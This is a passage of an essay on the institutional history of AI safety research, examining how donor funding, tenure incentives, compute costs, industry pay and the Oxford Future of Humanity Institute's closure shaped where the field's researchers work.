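One way round such difficulties was to employ people outside the university to work with those inside. Open Philanthropy gave $705,000 over two years to a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, partly so that it could hire machine-learning researchers to work with CHAI, the best-known academic centre in the field.

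### Grants to individuals

Other donors paid researchers who had no institution. The Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism, is the best-known source of such grants. Its grants listed on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, vary widely in size. In July 2021 the fund gave $80,000 for one person's research on optimisation, knowledge and agency, aimed at alignment. That October it gave $8,300 towards six months' work on a paper about open science and biological risk, and in January 2022 it gave $234,000 to try out a London organisation that hoped to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. These examples do not establish an average, but the first two grants are closer to a salary, or part of one, than to a research group's budget.

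AI Impacts had run on similar sums. Its founder reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

When no department can vouch for an applicant, a funder has to rely on a written plan, earlier work and the opinions of people who know the applicant. This can help someone with good ideas and no degree, but it also favours well-connected people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet a stranger from the beginning, but that it was "just so much easier" with someone he knew.

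A personal grant usually lasts from a few months to two years, and no funder has to offer another. The researcher has no employer to provide sick pay or a pension, and must often look for the next grant while doing the work that the current one supports. FLI's longer grants were only a little more secure, since FLI warned applicants that a committee would review the grants every year and would probably end or reduce some. Doctoral students are badly paid too, but they can usually expect several years of support and a degree at the end. Independent researchers have more freedom and can start within weeks of an award, which appeals to people who already know what to work on.

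### Backing people one knows

Donors' stated reasons were mostly about people. One aim in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* was to "identify and empower highly capable individuals" who wanted advanced AI to turn out well. This aim and Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled projects explain much about whom it funded. A donor who can't judge results for many years will look for signs that a researcher cares about the same problem, and knowing the researcher personally is one of the easier signs to check.

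The obvious objection is that a donor's friends and advisers come to decide what counts as good work. In the 2015 round, for example, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, advised Open Philanthropy and argued for 11 proposals in the first stage of review. Ten went forward and four of these won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the four would have reached the second stage without him, so his opinion probably changed about a tenth of the list of grants. His advice may well have been good, since Open Philanthropy's staff thought so and the final panel rejected at least four of the ten.

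By 2025 funders and researchers were much more closely connected. The publication Transformer, itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes funders and researchers who share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few cities. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal computations in detail) "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. When a few funders share a view, researchers who disagree have few others to ask for money, and outsiders have a reason to distrust the resulting research, even if Hendrycks is wrong about interpretability.

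Funding has been highly concentrated. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient gave more than $205 million to organisations and individuals concerned with "navigating transformative AI", about thirty times the whole FLI round. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that in 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million. By these estimates, Open Philanthropy gave 79% of the three funders' total.

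Published research shows the same pattern. In the July 2026 classification of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements. The Long-Term Future Fund came next among philanthropic funders with 10, and FLI had 8. These are minimum figures, partly because a nonprofit's staff may not credit the donor who funds their salaries. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five new grantmaking bodies in effective altruism since the start of 2023, but they have not changed the order.

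Nonprofits that depend on one large donor are at risk if that donor stops giving. Open Philanthropy gave Hendrycks's centre $1,866,559 for general support and called it an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. A university department that loses a grant may have to lay people off, but it still has students, teaching income and permanent staff.

### Whether donors caused the pattern

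Donor preference cannot explain why dedicated safety research began outside universities, because MIRI was already fifteen years old when FLI made its first grants. The first large grants do not fit that explanation either. FLI accepted applications from anyone and gave 89% of the money to universities, and Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley more than eighteen times as much as MIRI and AI Impacts together had received from FLI in 2015. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the final meeting of FLI's panel, said the panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. Open Philanthropy was not neutral, since it helped fund the round, but the list of winners supports its account. The rejected proposals remain confidential, so nobody outside can check whether academics and others had equal chances.

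At first, donors' grants seem to have gone where the applicants were. A university grant typically paid for part of a professor's time or a few years of a student's, while a nonprofit could use the same money to employ someone who worked only on safety. This would have produced more full-time safety researchers outside universities even if donors had no preference between the two. Later, one donor came to provide most of the philanthropic money, and its choices helped decide which nonprofits existed and how large they grew. Donor preference is therefore a plausible explanation for why the pattern grew after 2016, but a weak one for how it began. Donors also had little power over academic careers. They could pay a young researcher to study safety for three years, but the department would still decide whether that work deserved a permanent post.

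## 2016 to 2022: what a young academic risked by choosing AI safety

To get a permanent university post, a researcher has to satisfy an admissions committee, a thesis committee, a hiring department and the people who advise on tenure. By 2016 a student could attempt this while working on AI safety. CHAI had just opened at Berkeley, and FLI was funding about thirty university projects. But most of the people who would judge such a student worked on other subjects.

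### Admission and the thesis

Professors choose doctoral students mainly on grades, research experience and letters of recommendation. An applicant with a computer science degree was an ordinary candidate to study machine learning, whatever they thought about the dangers of AI, but one with a degree in mathematics or philosophy had to change fields.

Changing fields slightly lowers an applicant's chance of admission to a doctoral programme. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public university between 2013 and 2023. They used the wording of research abstracts to estimate how far each applicant's earlier degree was from the chosen programme. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points,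 against a base rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on the four-point scale had about the same effect.

Having a recommender who published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this penalty, although the result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance. A letter from any machine-learning professor would probably have had the same effect for a future safety researcher.

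The students who changed fields published as much as the others and were cited as often, but they graduated more slowly. At any given time, their graduation rate was 10.7% lower. If students were equally likely to finish in every year, that would add about seven months to a five-year doctorate. Most students finish within a few years of one another, so the real delay is probably shorter. Penalties of this size can't have kept many people out of universities.

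A doctoral student needs a supervisor who can judge the work, and few professors knew AI safety. A student whose supervisor had no interest in it could still study a related topic, such as how models perform on unfamiliar data, and hope that the work would prove useful for safety. The committee would judge the thesis as machine learning research.

### Hiring, probation and tenure

A hiring department looks at a candidate's conference papers, citations, letters and prospects of winning grants, and wants someone who can teach its courses. It usually advertises for a specialist in a recognised area, so a safety researcher had to apply as a specialist in something else. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites a finding by Duan and colleagues that a slight shift of research focus can benefit postdoctoral researchers looking for faculty posts. That benefit may not extend to a large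 shift towards a subject the department doesn't teach.

When a new professor comes up for tenure, the department asks senior people at other universities for letters comparing the candidate with others in the same subfield. This works badly for a new subject. If only a handful of senior people know it, some will be the candidate's collaborators, and the remaining letters have to come from people in neighbouring areas. The candidate's work also gets few citations, because few people are writing papers that could cite it.

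In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015. Their publication rates rose steeply during the probationary years and typically peaked in the year before tenure. The team found no such pattern among graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had gone to Europe or to government laboratories. After tenure, professors published more papers with unusual combinations of references, and a smaller share of their papers became highly cited. The team warns that these patterns don't prove that tenure caused the change. The patterns fit the common advice to leave risky work until after tenure.

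### How reviewers treat unusual work

Researchers who study science have measured some of the risk of doing unusual work. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) searched 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier article had cited together. Only 11% of articles contained a new pair. The paper scored articles on their new pairs, giving more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields, and classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

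Over 14 years, a highly novel article had 40% higher odds than a comparable ordinary article of being among the most-cited 1% in its field and year. That raises a 1% chance to about 1.4%, so nearly all highly novel articles still don't reach the top 1%. Highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be top-cited in their first three years and overtook them only from the fourth. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to overtake ordinary ones. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with an average impact factor (a measure of recent citations) 18% lower than expected.

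Novel articles were also more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. This is a problem for anyone facing a tenure review, because tenure letters come mostly from people in the candidate's own field.

Grant committees seem to be harder on work that spans disciplines. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, obtained all 18,476 proposals made to Australia's main scheme for basic research from 2010 to 2014, including the rejected ones. Applicants had to divide each project by percentage among 1,238 research fields. From these figures the authors calculated a score, IDD, which runs from 0 for a project in one field to 1 for an even mix of very distant fields. Their fitted line gives the chance of funding as

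P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × IDD)).

A project in a single field therefore had a 20.5% chance of being funded, and one with the highest possible interdisciplinarity score had a 14.7% chance. On average, an applicant would have to submit about five single-field proposals to win one grant, or about seven of the most interdisciplinary ones. The pattern held after adjusting for research field, year and type of university. It was unclear whether committees were biased or the interdisciplinary proposals were weaker.

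Journals are more receptive to novel work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined both accepted and rejected manuscripts at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. Editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. They accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. A paper can be both novel and conventional if it rests mostly on familiar literature and adds one unusual combination.

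*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) covers 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals. An increase of one standard deviation in the range of disciplines among a manuscript's references was associated with a 0.9-percentage-point higher chance of acceptance. The same increase in the range of its subject matter was associated with a 1.2-point lower chance. Manuscripts on mixed subjects were not at a disadvantage if their references were equally mixed, or if they were submitted to a journal that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary.

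None of these studies looked at safety papers specifically, and the two on peer review did not cover the large AI conferences. A paper on making image classifiers more reliable would look ordinary on most of these measures, unlike an argument about the goals of future machines that drew on philosophy and decision theory. There is also evidence from AI itself that changing topics can help. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* found that during the rise of deep learning, scientists' impact kept rising the further they moved from their earlier work, though most stayed fairly close to it. However, those scientists were moving in the same direction as much of their field and so had plenty of colleagues to cite them, while someone who moved into AI safety in 2016 had very few.

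The measured penalties are modest overall. Grant committees and citation counts taken soon after publication put unusual work at a disadvantage, but peer reviewers often don't. A young academic might still reasonably have feared the combined effect, because a department considers grants and citations together and decides on tenure only once.

### A calendar for a student who started in 2016

The table assumes a five-year doctorate, though many students take longer. The two columns show tenure 6 and 14 years after the doctorate, the shortest and longest times among the professors Tripodi and colleagues compared. The last two rows apply the delays that Wang and colleagues found, counting citations up to the end of the year before tenure.

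| | Early tenure | Late tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Starts doctorate | 2016 | 2016 |
| Finishes doctorate | 2021 | 2021 |
| Publication rate peaks | 2026 | 2034 |
| Receives tenure | 2027 | 2035 |
| Latest year to publish a highly novel paper and have four years of citations | 2023 | 2031 |
| Latest year to publish a moderately novel paper and have nine years of citations | 2018 | 2026 |

In the early case, a moderately novel paper would have to appear by the student's second or third year to gain full recognition in time. Wang and colleagues studied journal articles from 2001, and AI papers now collect citations faster, so these dates are probably too early. But a young professor still has little time to wait for colleagues to accept an unfamiliar idea.

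The professor also has to teach, apply for grants and sit on committees. If those duties took half the working week, the professor would have only three years for research in the six from 2021 to 2027, whereas a nonprofit could offer the same person nearly six.

By late 2026, the tenure system had decided little about this group. Even a student who started in 2016 and moved quickly would still be waiting for a tenure decision. If tenure kept them out of universities, it did so mostly through people's expectations. Expectations can change careers without producing any rejected candidates to count.

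### Whether pressure to publish distorts the work

Some safety researchers objected to academic incentives even for people who would succeed under them. They did so in the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that called for more peer-reviewed work. Simon, a commenter, argued that academics need papers, so they study what they can test on current systems and pick subproblems they can solve quickly. He thought progress would come instead from a few exceptional people who deeply understood the central difficulties.

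In reply, the post argued that universities ask for well-defined problems and concrete solutions, which the field needed, and that publishing supplies "tight feedback" and forces an author to be specific. It acknowledged that some people would chase publications for their own sake, but argued that this was better than the existing situation, in which nobody could measure much progress.

The tenure data partly support each of them. Professors did more unusual work after tenure, as Simon would expect. But their papers were more likely to become highly cited before it, so the pressure to earn tenure does not seem to lead mainly to work that colleagues ignore. Citations reflect what a field values at the time, though, so they can't fully answer Simon's complaint, which was partly about those values.

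Another commenter, Steven, doubted that universities were especially good even at well-defined problems. He pointed out that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had done a disproportionate share of the work on mechanistic interpretability. The author answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Steven proposed deciding case by case where a project would best be done, and the author agreed.

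Much depends on whether anyone can break the problem into parts without losing what makes it hard. One commenter suggested that the safety community create its own version of ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest, and leave academics to find the winning method. Another, Lukas, replied that simplifying the problem that well might be the hardest part. He seems right about MIRI's questions, but researchers did find smaller problems suitable for a thesis in interpretability and in teaching a system what people want.

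### Why fairness research stayed in universities

Tenure rules alone can't explain why dedicated safety research developed mostly outside universities. Research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally, grew quickly during the same years. Its young professors faced the same probation and the same kind of review, but the field still developed largely in universities, with substantial contributions from company researchers.

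Fairness researchers could study systems already in use. In 2016 journalists examined Florida court records and reported that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants. The company behind the score defended it by a different standard of fairness. A doctoral student could write down the two standards and work out whether one score could meet both.

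Suppose a score is used to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people each. In group A 50 people will reoffend, and in group B 20 will. In both groups the score marks 80% of future reoffenders as high-risk, and 80% of the people it marks do reoffend. In group A it wrongly marks 10 of the 50 people who will not reoffend, or 20%. In group B it wrongly marks 4 of the 80 who will not, or 5%. Except in special cases such as perfect prediction, no score can make all three rates equal across groups that reoffend at different rates. This result is a theorem with an obvious use, and computer science departments knew how to reward that kind of work.

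Fairness researchers could also draw on established fields. Lawyers, statisticians and social scientists had studied discrimination for decades, so a department could find senior people to write letters for a young fairness researcher. In 2018 the field gained its own conference, which gave young researchers a recognised place to publish. AI safety had fewer established fields to draw on, and nobody could collect data on the worst harms it addressed because they had not happened yet.

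The comparison with fairness researchers is imperfect because safety researchers could also get money from donors to work outside a university. Fairness researchers probably had fewer such offers, and some of them might have left too if they had been asked. But safety research shows the same divide. The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are problems that have data sets and scores. Academics worked in large numbers on safety problems that came in a form reviewers could assess. Tenure seems to have made the lack of an established discipline much more harmful to individual researchers, but not to have been the original obstacle.

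### Hiring by 2025 and 2026

By 2026, candidates could offer much better evidence. The number of frontier-safety papers at the three most important machine learning conferences had risen from nine in 2019 to 744 in 2025. A safety researcher applying for a post could now point to accepted papers, and the department could find people outside it who had written similar ones.

Departments had hired some younger people by then. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student when FLI made its first grants in 2015, and by September 2025 his university group had nine positions on McAleese's list. But the list had only 16 university groups, and students and temporary researchers usually fill most of the positions in a group, so there must have been few permanent ones. Some of the professors in these groups, including Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark, were well established before they took up safety.

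Established professors risked much less. Tripodi and colleagues found that about two thirds of academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, while almost none dropped all their old ones. So a tenured professor who became interested in AI safety would usually add it to an existing programme. That produces papers and trains some students, but it seldom produces a full-time safety researcher, which may partly explain why universities look so much stronger in counts of papers than of people.

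## From 2018: computing costs, model access and pay draw research into companies

MIRI's early research needed hardly any computing, because nobody had built the kind of machine it was about. Language models later gave safety researchers something to experiment on. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. As the models improved, researchers could run tests, instead of arguing from theory, to find out whether a model would mislead its user or help with a crime.

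These experiments have very different requirements. A researcher studying how a model learns an unwanted behavior in training may have to train one from scratch. Finding which parts of the model produce the behavior, or removing it, requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Measuring how often the behavior occurs requires only sending the model questions and reading the answers. Universities can no longer afford to train the largest models, but they can afford much of the other work.

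### Training large models

Academics used to build most of the largest AI systems. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute (processing power) for their time. Academic labs produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters (weights). Industry labs working alone produced 16 of them, and academic institutions working alone produced one.

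The gap in computing power also appeared in ordinary research. In papers at NeurIPS in 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. Some company teams had no better equipment than academics, but about 30% of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described the same shift in the journal *Science* in 2023, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of the field. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large companies and the 50 top-ranked universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning took off, while other universities had fallen behind, so compute divided universities from one another as well as from companies.

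By 2025 academics had almost stopped producing notable models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models that year, 87 from industry and one from academia. The count favours expensive models because a model can qualify by beating the best existing performance. It also covers model building in general, so it doesn't show who does safety research.

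Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, according to Transformer. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that an American computing department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million a year on all its research. A rich donor could pay for one training run, but the equipment would soon be out of date. Allen and Taufer cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, it grows about 4,000-fold during a five-year doctorate.

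Universities also lack the staff to train large models. Engineers have to divide a model among thousands of chips and keep the training run going when some fail, whereas doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

### Training small models and inspecting open ones

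Much useful research needs only a small model. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about their computing equipment. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some had to wait two or three days for a free one, and longer before conference deadlines. The survey gives only a rough picture because the team found respondents by word of mouth and on social media, and most were doctoral students.

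The team then worked out how long academics would need to train several well-known models, including Pythia, a family of open language models. The table shows the times on four A100 GPUs, which are common in data centres. The rental costs are based on the team's figure of about $650,000 to reserve a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years, or about $1.86 per GPU per hour. A group renting for a few weeks would probably pay a higher hourly rate.

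| Pythia model (parameters) | Days on four A100s | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | $500 |
| 410 million | 12 | $2,100 |
| 1 billion | 18 | $3,200 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | $12,600 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | $30,300 |

For most of these models, time is a bigger obstacle than money. The largest would cost about half of a $60,000-a-year FLI grant, but it would take more than five months on a typical researcher's four GPUs. These times assume careful tuning. With default settings, the one-billion-parameter model would take 41 days instead of 18.

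A student can use such models to study how training data affect what a model learns. But these models are far too weak for the long, complicated tasks on which a frontier model might do serious harm, so results from them may not apply to frontier models.

Researchers can get around this by using open models, because someone else has paid for the training and published the weights. Memory is then the main constraint. A parameter usually takes two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes and fits on a desktop GPU that cost $1,300 in 2024. Retraining all its weights in the standard way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, which requires at least two A100 GPUs at $19,000 each. Researchers often save memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

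The largest open models are free to download, but many groups cannot run them. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 gigabytes and fill 25 A100s, which would have cost $475,000 in 2024, not counting the machines that house them. Compressed versions need less memory, but 41% of Khandelwal's respondents could not run one job across several machines at their institution.

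Academics took up open models quickly. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. But companies decide which models to release, so they have a good deal of influence over what everyone else studies.

### Querying closed models

Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through an API, a connection that lets a program send text to the model and receive its answers. Stanford HAI lists this as the most common form of release in 2025, with 45 of the 95 notable models. The cost of an experiment is

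cost = N × T × p,

where N is the number of runs, T the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in each run, and p the price per token. Suppose the price is $10 per million tokens. Ten thousand short exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100, which any group can afford. A thousand runs of an AI agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, might use a million tokens each and cost $10,000. Thorough tests of agents can therefore use up a noticeable part of a small grant.

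Companies and public bodies give some academics free access. In *After the Award* (2026), the chemist Olga Lavinda compared ten such programmes, six run by frontier AI companies. Most were clear about who could apply but vague about what came next. Six gave no duration for access. In eight or nine, the terms left it unclear whether a researcher could start work without further approval from the university.

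Lavinda had this problem. She won a 25-seat workspace for her research team, but her university required staff to consult its technology office before acquiring AI products, even free ones. Eighteen days after she asked for approval, she had received only an automated ticket. This is one case, and her project was not about safety, but a small nonprofit without a separate technology office could probably have started the same week.

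Free credits don't give researchers access to a closed model's internals. An outsider who can only send the model questions cannot trace how it reaches an answer or compare versions saved during training. Outsiders also see little of how the public uses the model. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, companies' access to data from large-scale use is hard to overstate. A university group cannot buy such access with a grant unless the company agrees.

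David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to work on the best models. He said some feel that research without such access is less relevant. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. A researcher who leaves a university for better access could gain only slightly more and have less freedom to publish.

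### Pay and hiring

AI researchers as a whole put more weight on skilled people than on compute in 2022. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 of them in the United States, about two thirds at universities. Among respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first and about a fifth said they would buy compute first.

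Academics and company researchers in the survey also reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours. This does not necessarily contradict the fivefold gap at NeurIPS, because an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one that does several times the work. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released and before most of the growth in frontier safety papers. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough in future. The survey is therefore good evidence that a lack of compute did not hold back most AI research, but much weaker evidence about experiments on the largest models.

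Pay matters if skilled people are scarce. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. A student who could have earned that median would give up about four years' pay over a five-year doctorate. However, few new graduates could get such a job, and someone who has finished a doctorate would compare the company's offer with a professor's salary, which is much higher than a stipend.

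In 2004 about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The trend since then is less clear because Stanford HAI's statements about it conflict. It reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% went into academia. It also says that industry's share had "stayed flat" since 2022, but that the number of new PhDs grew by 22% and all the growth went to academia, which would have lowered industry's share.

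Boston (2026), in *AI in Academia*, puts industry's share of new AI PhDs at 77% in 2022. By 2024 the total had grown by 22%. If the number going into industry had stayed the same, industry's share would have fallen to 77 ÷ 1.22, or about 63%, which is almost exactly the reported figure. So the number probably stayed flat while the share fell. Companies still took about twice as many new AI PhDs as universities did, but their lead had stopped growing.

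Companies also hired professors, and by the late 2010s they were taking about eight times as many AI faculty from American universities as in 2006. Each professor who leaves could have supervised several students, so a few departures can do lasting damage to a subject as small as AI safety. Departments are still losing faculty. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 90% of responding departments reported losing at least one faculty member in 2025. That figure probably includes retirements and moves to other universities, so it is weak evidence of how many left for companies.

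High pay attracts people to companies, but some have left for universities or nonprofits. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He recalled that OpenAI had room for research with no commercial use, but suspected that it had since become harder to stay insulated from the business. The founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also came from AI companies. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the internal workings of models and was about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia was "not hurting for students".

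### Shared computers and the NVIDIA pledge

Governments have tried to narrow the hardware gap by providing computers that many universities share. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. An older programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions. But the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on such national resources between 2014 and 2023, so the universities that already had the best equipment benefited most.

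Some public machines are large. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 23,536 recent NVIDIA chips in JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, and 10,752 in Alps, in Switzerland. Colossus 1, a company cluster, has 200,000. That is about 8.5 times as many as JUPITER, which scientists from many fields share. CMSWire's *Universities Woefully Under Resourced for AI Research Fight for Change* reports that Empire AI, New York's shared university cluster, had only 96 GPUs in its first phase.

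The chipmaker NVIDIA made the largest offer aimed specifically at safety. On 14 October 2026 it pledged compute worth $250 million over five years to Britain for research on the safety and security of AI agents, CNA reported. Most of the $50 million a year will go to the wider British research community. A smaller part will support Imperial College London and two new laboratories: BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

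At the 2024 Amazon rate used above, $50 million would pay for about 3,000 A100s running all year. That would give about 770 researchers four GPUs each, but it is only about 3% of the number needed to train a frontier model in 2025. Newer chips are more expensive and more powerful, so these figures are only a rough guide. The gift could transform work on open models in British universities without making any of them a frontier developer.

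The value of NVIDIA's pledge depends on details the company had not settled when it announced the pledge, including who will supply the computing and on what commercial terms. The announcement mentions only compute, so universities may have to find money for engineers' salaries elsewhere. NVIDIA also has an interest in the results, since some of the research will use its software for running agents securely.

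### What compute explains

Compute and model access are a good explanation for why companies do most of the research that depends on training frontier models, examining their internals or watching how the public uses them. Researchers have to do this work at a company or with its permission, even if a generous donor funds their university. Companies also pay more, which makes it easier for them to recruit people who can do the work.

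University groups can afford to work on theory, policy and the interpretability of small open models, and to run experiments that need only a few thousand queries to a closed model. The same costs therefore do not explain where people work on theory or policy, and they explain little about where people do the other work. The number of conference papers on safety has grown rapidly since 2023, which suggests that many academics have found problems they can afford to study.

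Computing costs and model access are an even weaker explanation for the nonprofits. On McAleese's list for 2025, nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes had far more technical posts than the large companies did. People who mainly wanted access to frontier models had little reason to choose a nonprofit, which has no frontier model and must ask a developer for access, just as a university does. A nonprofit can, however, pay more than a doctoral stipend, hire engineers as permanent staff and rent GPUs without waiting for a university office. These advantages made it easier for nonprofits to run experiments on language models, but they came from greater freedom in hiring and spending, and would have existed even if computing had been cheap.

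## Institutes without a department of their own, 2005 to 2024

An academic whose department would not create a post in AI safety could use outside money to set up an institute inside a university. Nick Bostrom did this at Oxford in 2005. His Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024 after a long conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. Dozens of its former members now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

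### What the host controls

A university institute is usually not a separate legal body, so the university employs its staff and holds its grants. A department (at Oxford, a faculty) administers both. The department also admits and teaches students, issues contracts, approves funding applications, helps choose who sits on hiring panels and has a say in promotion. An institute's director can choose its research topics but needs the department's cooperation to pay researchers.

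Belonging to a department causes an institute little trouble when the two share a subject. But AI safety draws on philosophy, computer science and policy, and an institute that needs all three still has to belong to one department. Grant committees already gave interdisciplinary proposals somewhat worse odds, and members of the host department must also judge candidates from fields they don't know. The Global Priorities Institute's job advertisement *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* describes a post at Oxford in partnership with the Department of Economics, but the economist would belong to the Faculty of Philosophy. After the four-year contract, the economist would probably need a job offer from other economists.

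*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the fullest account of FHI from inside. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked there from January 2006 until it closed. He recalls that outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, so FHI had to favour candidates whose work those members could understand. It was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. People without a conventional academic career were also very hard to hire, which sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups. From 2018 FHI paid scholarships to doctoral students, but their degrees were in subjects such as law, engineering, computer science and zoology.

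FHI also depended on the faculty to release its money. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Staff jokingly made this a unit of effort called "the Oxford".

### Growth inside a philosophy faculty

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy when James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of this paid for Bostrom and three researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years. Sandberg notes that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. To pay its bills, FHI took on some work that its members thought less important, including a European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement. It also wrote papers that other academics would recognise, and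 produced 40 journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007.

AI became a main subject at FHI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and its members later began publishing at AI conferences, partly to answer AI researchers who doubted that the subject had any scientific content.

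The book's success brought in much more money. In the eleven years to 2016, FHI had received about £4.2 million from Martin's school at Oxford, the insurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the earlier total and was the largest donation the faculty had ever received. FHI grew to about 40 staff.

Much of the £13.3 million that the field's largest donor offered the university was never spent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, and later its refusal to allow them.

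### The freeze and the closure

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough writes that by the late 2010s FHI had more staff than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI's researchers had no duty to teach, so the faculty did not depend on them to run its courses.

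The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that it was occasionally eased after negotiation.

A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because its staff were on short contracts. Dismissing someone from Oxford was practically impossible, so FHI hired people for two or three years and then offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it meant FHI had to keep hiring to maintain its size. At that renewal rate, a group of 40 with no recruits would shrink to about 12 after one round of contracts. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

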